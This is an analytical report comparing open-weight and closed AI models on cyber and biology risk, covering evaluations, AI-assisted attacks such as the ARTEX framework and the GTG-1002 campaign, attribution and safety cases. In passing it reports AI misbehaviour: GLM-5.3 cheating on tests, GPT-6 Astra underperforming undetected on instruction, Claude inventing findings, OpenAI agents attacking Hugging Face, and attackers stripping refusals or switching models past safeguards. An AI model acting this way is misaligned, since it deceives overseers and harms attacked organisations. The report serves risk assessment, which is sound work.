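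Other evaluators make similar comparisons with different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a figure from Epoch AI's cyber index for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) summarises a CAISI evaluation that also covers coding, science, reasoning and mathematics.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Gap |
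|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Signal and Syntax, CAISI's five fields | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Leading models of the time | About 8 months |
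| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. About four months later, anyone could download a model with similar results on short tasks.

Open-weight models may now trail the leading models by fewer months without being any closer in ability. If the time horizon for cyber tasks doubles every eight months, as AISI first estimated, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that the leading models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

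### Kimi K3 and later comparisons

AISI's first comparison could not show how soon open models would match the sudden improvement that closed models made in April 2026. The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) offered some early evidence in July. The two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. They used The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier, and ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University.

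ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. It measures how far a model progresses, from triggering a flaw to running code of its own choosing, which is the most severe outcome. The table combines the institutes' results with the exact averages in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
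|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

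Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after the first closed model had done so. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. That one success still proves that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has access. Kimi K3 is far behind the leading models, but that should give little reassurance to a small business with poor security.

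Later tests differ on the size of the gap. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A November comparison by the evaluation company Vals AI found a much smaller gap. A DeepSeek model scored 73 percent, and a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to approved partners scored 81 percent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on reporting by WIRED.

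Vals used two simulated environments. In the harder one, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's achieved 21. The overall figures are averages across the two environments, according to the-geek.ru. If Vals weighted the environments equally, DeepSeek's model must have scored about 78 percent in the easier one, slightly above OpenAI's 75 percent. Two environments are too few to show that the models are nearly equal in general.

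In another November test, the Israeli company A Security had models search purpose-built web applications for planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of them per run, while GLM-5.3 and the best closed model each found 86 percent. Each application had 14 flaws, so the difference amounts to one flaw. The test included five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic. All the models ran inside A Security's own four-agent system, which may account for some of their success.

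A plausible explanation for these differences is that open models have nearly caught up with closed models on common weaknesses but still trail on difficult ones. Web applications and ordinary company networks give a weaker model more chances to succeed than a modern browser does. Vals' results fit this explanation, since OpenAI's model pulled ahead only in the harder environment.

### Why the tests may understate open models

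AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated open models because it did not tune its methods to them. Better tools can make a large difference. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and came 15th of 18 models. When the firm connected Sonnet to software that managed hacking tools and kept it on task, it closed a 67-point gap and rivalled Mythos. Sonnet is a closed model, and Booz Allen had not tried the same with open ones, but an attacker could.

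Attackers can also combine models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) compared two open models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 overall but approached the problems differently, so the two were more capable together. Testing each model alone would not reveal this gain.

Comparing models at equal token limits ignores differences in price. AISI estimates that an attempt on a cyber range with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus attempt would buy 71 with DeepSeek. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 51 percent chance of at least one success. The advantage would be much smaller if the model got stuck at the same step every time. This is quite possible, since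 DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model seven months older.

Cheating can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

### The missing evidence in biology

Few public biology results exist for 2026 open-weight models. AISI's comparison covers only cyber, and AISI warns against applying it to other capabilities. The main exception is a test by SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web.

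If that finding is right, the best open models probably beat specialists on several written exams, because closed models already did so in mid-2025. Such exam results are not evidence that the models would help a novice in a laboratory, and no public trial like Active Site's appears to have tested a 2026 open-weight model.

This shortage of evidence is more serious for open models than for closed ones. The publisher of an open model cannot depend on safeguards, so it needs much stronger evidence that the model cannot help novices make known weapons.

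### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI tried to produce evidence of this kind before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with strong machine-learning skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch.

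The team first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate almost to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking-competition problems. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed o3 model and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the extra training raised the model's scores considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The modified gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below it on the others. On four SecureBio tests, its average score was about the same as o3's and 3 to 5 points higher than that of DeepSeek's model. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

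The training made little difference in cyber. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. The failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and tool use. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High capability in biology or cyber.

This test was much more demanding than measuring how often the published version refuses. But the conclusion depended on the models available that summer. OpenAI used o3 as its main reference for what counted as below High, and it had given the public little explanation of o3's own rating. It also argued that gpt-oss added little because another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. Two of the three open models were too new to be included in SecureBio's part of the study, so a few months earlier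 the same scores might have looked like a clear advance.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same dangerous training, so their comparison probably erred on the side of caution by overstating how much of an advance gpt-oss was. Their estimate of its absolute ability is less reliable, because they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try to restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also used o3 to create some of the practice material, and an attacker with a better model today could probably create better material.

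A year later, Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, after which Z.ai released it. Two weeks is long enough for many automated cyber tests, but not for a laboratory trial.

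### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

Safeguards around an open model are easy to remove, so some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering hazardous documents from the pre-training data, the text used in the first stage of training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue in *Deep ignorance* (2025) that this makes safeguards resistant to tampering. This is plausible because a model that has learned to refuse still has the knowledge, whereas someone who wants to restore missing knowledge has to find the material and train the model on it.

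The gpt-oss study offers a limited test of data filtering. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several kinds of biology data. After removing both models' refusals, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. The two performed similarly in biology, so the reduction had no substantial effect. This is only weak evidence against filtering, because halving general biology data is much less drastic than removing every document on a dangerous technique. Filtering is also limited because a model with a web browser can look up information missing from its training data.

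Data filtering is harder to apply in cyber. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that data filtering, safety training and output filters all fail against attackers who control an open-weight model. The skills needed to find and exploit a flaw overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair software, so a developer cannot remove them without making the model worse at programming. The gpt-oss results fit this argument, because general weaknesses limited the model's performance and developers work hard to remove such weaknesses for ordinary customers.

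Kimi K3 may be a partial counterexample. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits, since Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests and the copied outputs would contain few examples of such attacks. If so, missing training data did limit the model's cyber skills. But the allegation is unproven, and anyone with the weights could train the model further on cyber tasks.

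### Does one more release matter?

Supporters of open release often argue that if attackers can already download an equally helpful model, releasing another adds little marginal risk, and withholding it mostly deprives legitimate users. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because it would have few ways to intervene after release.

Considerable help with hacking is already available. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved each of a set of hacking challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. Because this help already exists, an open-weight model that can do the same adds less danger than one would infer from its score alone.

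For an attacker, Claude Code is not equivalent to an open-weight model, because Anthropic can block an account or tighten its filters. The fairest baseline for an open release is other open models plus whatever attackers can reliably get from closed ones. In their biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper estimate of what attackers could extract. If the real o3 stopped some attackers, that comparison understated how much gpt-oss added.

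Small increases can also accumulate, as in the bicycle-theft example. Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and scored 7.8 points higher on ExploitBench. Seven increases of that size would take open models from GLM-5.2's 24.4 percent to 79 percent, above the leading US models' average in July. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem themselves and recommend that publishers also consider absolute risk, in case a series of releases reaches High or Critical without any obvious jump.

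The baseline also changes, because publishers of open-weight models can always cite a stronger closed model, such as GPT-6 Astra. If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, one would match Astra between January and April 2027. That date is uncertain. Epoch AI considers it hard to predict when open models will match Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, because both were well above the earlier trend.

The marginal-risk argument is therefore strongest for a model that closely resembles existing open ones and weakest for the first open model to reach a new level of danger. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 achieved the most severe outcome on any ExploitBench task. The first open model to do so reliably would add a great deal of risk, even if several closed models could already do it.

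### What defenders and researchers gain

Open weights have substantial benefits. Organisations can run a model privately without sending confidential data to a provider, adapt it to their own systems, and keep using it for as long as they like, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model. Researchers can examine its internal workings, and AISI's own safety researchers rely on this access. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how a Chinese open-weight model helped in the defence when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

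Low prices help defenders too. Vals put the cost of an attempt with DeepSeek's model at $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol. Vals's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, thinks this gives security teams a strong incentive to use open models, according to the-geek.ru. Those teams may need to supervise the models closely. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash strayed from its assigned task more often than the other models, which in real work could lead it to access systems without permission.

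RAND points out that testing only attack skills leaves out what defenders gain from the same models. A full comparison would count both the flaws that defenders find and repair with an open model and the flaws that attackers exploit with it. The result would depend heavily on timing, because a defender who finds a flaw still has to get the repair installed on every affected machine.

The marginal-risk argument also applies to the benefits for defenders. A new open model that is no better than existing ones adds little for attackers or defenders, but a much better one helps both more. Delaying the release of such a model gives defenders who have access to strong closed models time to fix vulnerabilities, but defenders without that access have to wait for a better tool.

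## Real incidents and the problem of attributing them to a model

Records of real attacks could show whether open-weight or closed models do more harm in practice, but only if investigators can tell which model the attackers used, and often they can't. Press reports of an "AI attack" also tend to merge four questions that each need a different kind of evidence.

- *Who did it?* Investigators compare the attackers' servers, language, targets and habits with those of known groups. Sometimes the police make arrests.
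- *Did the attackers use AI?* Great speed is a clue, though an ordinary script can also work fast. Traces of a known AI attack tool are better evidence.
- *Which model did they use?* A victim's network records the commands that reach it, but usually not which model wrote them. Investigators need the provider's logs or the attacker's own machines.
- *Would the attack have happened without that model?* Logs cannot settle this. Investigators would have to compare similar attackers with and without the model, or work out what else the attackers could have used.

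Incidents can be hard to attribute to a model because police may arrest a hacker without learning which chatbot he used, and a provider that knows exactly what its model did for a customer may never learn the customer's real name.

### The campaign that Anthropic reported

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its Claude Code agent. Anthropic named the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and described it as sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports a handful of confirmed intrusions among about 30 targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

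The evidence that the attackers used Claude is strong, because their requests went through Anthropic's own service. Anthropic judged how independently Claude had worked partly by its speed, which reached several operations per second. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

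Anthropic does not explain in its report how it connected the group to the Chinese state, so outsiders have less evidence about who the attackers were. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude, so the group may have used other models too.

The 80 to 90 percent figure is Claude's share of the work, which doesn't show how much of the harm depended on Claude. Anthropic says the group was well-resourced and relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source hacking tools, so the group could probably have carried out some of these intrusions without AI. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its claims. But if staff time limited the group, cutting the human share of the work to between 10 and 20 percent would have let the same people attack five to ten times as many targets. Claude may have increased the number of attacks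 more than it improved the chance that any one of them would succeed.

### Attacks on three governments

In the autumn of 2026, three public authorities reported AI-assisted attacks without naming a model. The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October. On 19 November it confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" that had forced it to shut down several applications, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its online export permit system on 25 November and restored the system three days later. On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools had enabled an attack on his government's welfare and pensions department, which took some services offline, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack*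 (2026).

Canada said only that the attackers appeared to have used AI. It did not identify them, say whether they had stolen anything, or link the breach to the other two. Its officials added that many of the techniques were well known and that AI let attackers find and use weaknesses more quickly. Daily Sabah's *Canada says govt networks likely hit by AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that investigations were still under way.

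More is known about the tool used in the Commission's case. CERT-EU, which oversees cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, reportedly found that the attackers had used ARTEX, an open-source program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. A Chinese engineer published ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after criminals adopted it, but copies still circulate. CERT-EU says that several groups around the world have used it to automate their campaigns.

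ARTEX has no model of its own. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* points out that operators can configure it to run on Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi. Traces of ARTEX on a network are good evidence that the attackers used AI, but they don't show which model.

The FBI has examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. In a notice of 13 November, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, it says that Chinese models are the most common on them, mainly DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable and cheap and have no obvious safeguards against this use. If nothing else is known about an ARTEX attack, DeepSeek is therefore a reasonable guess, but other people's attacks would be weak grounds for blaming a particular model for the attack on the Commission.

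Some officials have claimed more than this evidence supports. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that AI attacks all come from Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). But IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* reports that the security company Check Point found American models configured on three of ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left their databases exposed. Even if those ten were a random sample, the share of all ARTEX installations with American models could be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, and the sample was not random because it included only unusually careless operators.

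Arrests are the strongest evidence of who carried out an attack. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX, but it does not name the model used.

### Attacks with several models

Some attackers use more than one model in one operation. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies. Check Point's *AI Has Crossed From Assistant to Operator* (2026) describes how the operator used Claude Code to break in and explore the networks, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen data and assign further tasks. Investigators learned this only after they recovered material from the attacker's servers, according to Express Computer's *AI attacks are no longer experimental*.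 Each provider's logs would have covered only part of the operation.

A separate attack on South Korean banks exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. The attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but also ran Claude Code and Grok. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that researchers know this because he left prompts, session histories and configuration files in folders anyone could open. In another campaign, by the China-linked group VAPOR PANDA, the security company CrowdStrike identified DeepSeek as the main model but could not identify a second commercial model, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

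Responsibility is hard to divide between models. If the operator in Mexico needed both Claude and GPT-4.1, removing either one would have stopped the attack. If each model is assigned all the harm it was necessary for, the two shares add up to 200 percent. If instead either model could also have done the other's work, removing only one would have changed nothing. Each provider could then accurately say that its model made no difference, even if the operator could not have carried out the attack without AI.

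Check Point observed one such substitution. On the exposed installations, safeguards triggered only while an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. In Anthropic's logs, this might look like a success for its safeguards, although the attack may have continued.

A model may also have learned from another model's outputs, as the US government alleges Kimi K3 did from Anthropic's Fable. Bessent said in July that officials were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. If an attacker used Kimi K3, investigators would be right to name it, but part of its skill might have come from Fable. Anthropic would have no record of the attack, and at most a record of the earlier requests that produced the training data. A watermark would show that outputs had passed from one model to another, but not that any hacking skill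 had passed with them.

### What former Boko Haram members reported

Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, based her study of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram on the recollections of former members, conducting 57 interviews with 27 of them. They said the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and design explosive devices. Premium Times examined the 93-page report for its article *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* and found no forensic evidence, platform records or technical data linking the group to the chatbots.

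The interviews are still valuable, because outsiders had previously learned about such groups' use of AI mainly from traces online. Former members of both factions described using it. One recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said the group had learned from AI that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. But his account doesn't establish whether the advice improved the results, or whether experienced commanders would have reached the same conclusion without it. Juelich cautions that the study documents members' belief that AI made them more effective and cannot measure whether it did.

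The interviews are weaker evidence about which chatbot gave which advice. According to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, the factions set up specialised units that answered fighters' questions, so many fighters may have seen an answer without knowing which model wrote it. Provider logs could help, but *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that foreign trainers had supplied laptops with software that hides a user's location and encrypts data. A provider would therefore find it hard to recognise these users among millions of others.

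Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, sees AI as a "force multiplier" for such groups and thinks it is less likely to lead to new kinds of attack. The attacks that former members described used conventional weapons, so they would fall outside the weapons clause of California's definition of catastrophic risk, no matter how many people they killed.

### Why closed models appear more often in reports

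Providers of closed models can search their logs for misuse and publish what they find. Nobody has such logs for an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) identifies four main ways attackers obtain AI, and each leaves a different record.

| How the attacker gets the model | What the provider may be able to see | What it may miss |
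|---|---|---|
| An account with a commercial provider | Requests, replies and account details | Work done with other models |
| Stolen access credentials | Requests and replies | The attacker's identity, because the account belongs to someone else |
| A criminal service that uses a commercial model | Requests from the service | The service's customers |
| An open-weight model on the attacker's own machine | Nothing | The whole operation |

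Stolen credentials can make a legitimate customer look like the attacker. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents in a large campaign to steal access keys for AI models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the thieves used the stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more. Criminal services can also hide the model from their own customers, as EvilTokens does by choosing it for them out of view.

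Providers of closed models can publish a great deal about misuse. For example, the online malware library Malpedia lists 37 separately numbered groups under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. A count of published cases may therefore reflect how carefully a company looks for misuse and how much it discloses.

Suppose attackers carry out 100 serious operations, 30 with closed models and 70 with privately run open ones. If half of the closed-model cases and only 5 percent of the open-model cases become public, the public learns of 15 closed-model cases and three or four open-model ones. Closed models then account for about 81 percent of the reports but 30 percent of the operations. Dividing the reported odds that an operation used a closed model by the ratio of the two disclosure rates, which is ten in this example, would correct them, but nobody knows that ratio for real attacks.

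The ARTEX findings, in which Chinese models dominate, avoid part of this bias because researchers took them from attackers' machines. But they are biased in other ways, since they cover only users of one tool by a Chinese developer and overrepresent people who secure their servers badly. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) notes that more capable actors leave far fewer traces in open forums. Attackers who use an open-weight model also don't necessarily run it privately. If VAPOR PANDA used DeepSeek through a hosted service, some company had a record of those requests, whether or not it examined them.

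The number of attacks is also uncertain. The internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 exposed ARTEX control panels, of which about 815 looked like distinct deployments, far more than the handful of campaigns that researchers had described. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that only 155 of the machines also ran another tool that Censys classes as a threat. The rest may include security staff testing their own systems, so the count could overstate criminal use. The count also misses installations hidden behind firewalls, which would make it too low.

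### How much harm depends on the model

Suppose that 1,000 people attempt an attack, that 5 percent would succeed without AI, and that AI multiplies the success rate by *R*. If *R* is 1.42, the number of successes rises from 50 to 71. The extra 21 are about 30 percent of the total. In general, the share of successes due to AI is

1 − 1/*R*

The share is 50 percent when *R* is 2 and 75 percent when *R* is 4, so *R* must exceed 2 for a successful AI-assisted attack to be more likely than not to have depended on the AI. The figure of 1.42 is the Active Site trial's pooled estimate of *R*, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. At the top of that range, the share would be 62 percent. A value below 1 would mean that AI had reduced the number of successes.

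The formula depends on several assumptions.

- *AI does not change the number of attempts.* If it also doubled the number of attempts, the total would rise by a factor of 2.84, and 65 percent of successes would be due to AI.
- *People who use AI are otherwise like those who don't.* A randomised trial ensures this approximately. In real attacks, the more skilled criminals may also be the first to adopt AI, which would make *R* look too high.
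- *AI never spoils an attempt that would have succeeded.* Suppose that 33 of 100 people would succeed without AI and 47 succeed with it. If bad advice ruined five attempts, AI must have made 19 others succeed, and the share rises from 30 to 40 percent.
- *The multiplier applies to real attacks.* The 1.42 comes from novices doing harmless laboratory tasks. It says little about experts, newer models or cyberattacks.

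The number of attempts matters most in cyber. Microsoft found that ARTEX uses only existing techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. It might therefore hardly change a skilled team's chance of success against any one target, so *R* would be close to 1. But if it let the team attack five times as many targets at the same success rate, 80 percent of the team's successes would be due to AI. For a criminal with little skill, both *R* and the number of attempts could rise.

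Applying the formula to one model means comparing it with the best substitute. If a model multiplies success by 3 and an available alternative multiplies it by 2.7, AI as a whole still accounts for 67 percent of successes, but that model accounts for only 1 − 2.7/3, or 10 percent. This assumes that attackers know about the alternative and can switch easily, as the operator who abandoned Opus 5.5 did.

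A closed model's share will probably shrink as open-weight models narrow the gap. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* also observes that the gap is narrowing.

No published study gives a reliable *R* for real intrusions, and even the number of successes is often unclear. The FBI says the compromise of ConnectWise's backup service gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customer environments. But iAfrica reports that, according to Microsoft, the attackers *attempted* to access that many, and that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they had compromised. The Vanguard USA reports that VAPOR PANDA breached about 140 targets, whereas iTnews reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations.

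A lot of activity may also produce no harm. In one cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point examined, agents exchanged 400,791 messages while pursuing 292 objectives without further prompting from the operator. They found serious weaknesses but earned the attacker nothing, partly because they sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft.

### The absence of a mass-casualty attack

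No publicly known biological or chemical attack with mass casualties has depended on an AI model. Such attacks were already so rare, though, that a few years without one would be likely even if AI had made them much more common. The example experts usually cite, Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack in Tokyo, killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*.

Suppose that without AI one such attack would occur every 30 years on average. Models had begun to beat specialists on several biology exams by mid-2025, about a year and a half before December 2026. If attacks occur independently and AI has had no effect, the chance of seeing none in that time is 95 percent. If AI had made them ten times as frequent, the chance would still be 61 percent. Someone who initially considered no effect and a tenfold increase equally likely, and ruled out anything else,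 should now put the chance of the tenfold increase at 39 percent.

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a year and a half without an attack rules out only an increase in the attack rate of about 60-fold or more. Ruling out a tenfold increase would take nine years without an attack. The delay between planning and attack weakens the evidence further, because a group that started a two-year project in mid-2025 would not have finished.

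It is also unclear why there have been no attacks. The models may have been too weak, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody with the other necessary skills and materials may have tried. Provider records give some information about interest. Digital Trends reported that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after a model upgrade, and that experts judged some of the information in the conversations dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges. Some of these users may have been curious or writing fiction, so the number of questions is a poor estimate of the number of would-be attackers.

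A quiet period would be more informative for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because cyberattacks are so frequent. VAPOR PANDA alone targeted more than 200 organisations in less than two weeks. If AI greatly increased the success rate of ordinary intrusions, defenders should see the effect within months. Single incidents that cause $1 billion in losses are much rarer, so their absence should be interpreted as cautiously as in biology.

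### Tracing a biological attack

After a biological attack, investigators might struggle even with the first of the four questions. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American group that advises on biological threats, held an event on attribution at the Atlantic Council in November 2026. A summary in Homeland Security Newswire says that attribution has advanced since the anthrax attacks of 2001, but that the United States is still not fully ready to identify who is responsible for the next attack. AI could make this harder by designing biological agents that existing methods cannot trace, but it could also help investigators. The company Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens.

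Such a tool might help to show that someone had used AI to design a pathogen. It would be much less useful if a chatbot had only explained how to grow a known pathogen, because that advice would leave no distinctive mark in the organism. Investigators would need the suspect's devices or a provider's logs to learn which model had helped. If the attacker had run an open-weight model at home and destroyed the computer, investigators might identify the attacker and the pathogen but never find out that a model was involved.

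## What evidence would give reasonable assurance

Incident records cannot show how many attacks depended on a model, and each kind of test covers only part of the route to harm. A developer that wants to claim more than any one of these sources supports has to combine the evidence and explain how it fits together. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and rail do this by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A case for a chatbot behind filters therefore does not cover the same model with the filters off.

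### How a safety case works

In their 2024 template for a cyber safety case, Goemans and colleagues break the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into claims narrow enough to test. The developer first separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. For familiar kinds, it picks combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests the model on a harmless stand-in for each. It can't write tests for attacks nobody has imagined, so for new kinds it relies on monitoring after release, a written procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

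The example of the non-expert and the apprentice, mentioned earlier, shows how the argument for one of these narrower claims works.

- *A bounded claim.* The model does not let a technical non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
- *Ways it could be false.* The tasks might not resemble the real work, the apprentice's score might be a guess, or the testers might have failed to bring out the model's best performance.
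- *Evidence against each.* Real apprentices and non-experts attempt the same tasks. Testers improve their prompts and tools until more effort makes little difference, and outsiders review the transcripts.
- *Remaining doubt.* A state may have a private collection of software flaws on which to train the model, and volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than criminals.

Goemans and colleagues want developers to openly list the ways a claim could be false. A critic can then dispute a particular claim, which is hard when a company publishes only a table of scores and a conclusion.

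The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities in later versions. Probabilities would show how quickly doubt accumulates in a long argument, even when each step is plausible. If a case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95 percent sure of each, it can be only about 60 percent sure that all ten are true. To be 95 percent sure of all ten, it would need about 99.5 percent confidence in each. The model may still be safe if one claim is false, so the developer's confidence that the model is safe is at least 60 percent.

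Some of the template's assumptions have become harder to defend. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be able to deliberately underperform in tests. Two years later, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected when told to. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, from the same period as the template, sketches a similar inability argument but does not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

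*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a second type of safety case, the control safety case, for models that already have the dangerous skill. The developer argues that refusals and other measures prevent misuse, and the main evidence comes from red teaming, in which testers try to defeat those measures.

### Safety cases for training

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI also needed an argument that covered models still in training. On 29 September 2026, it proposed that developers write a safety case before starting reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance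 reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

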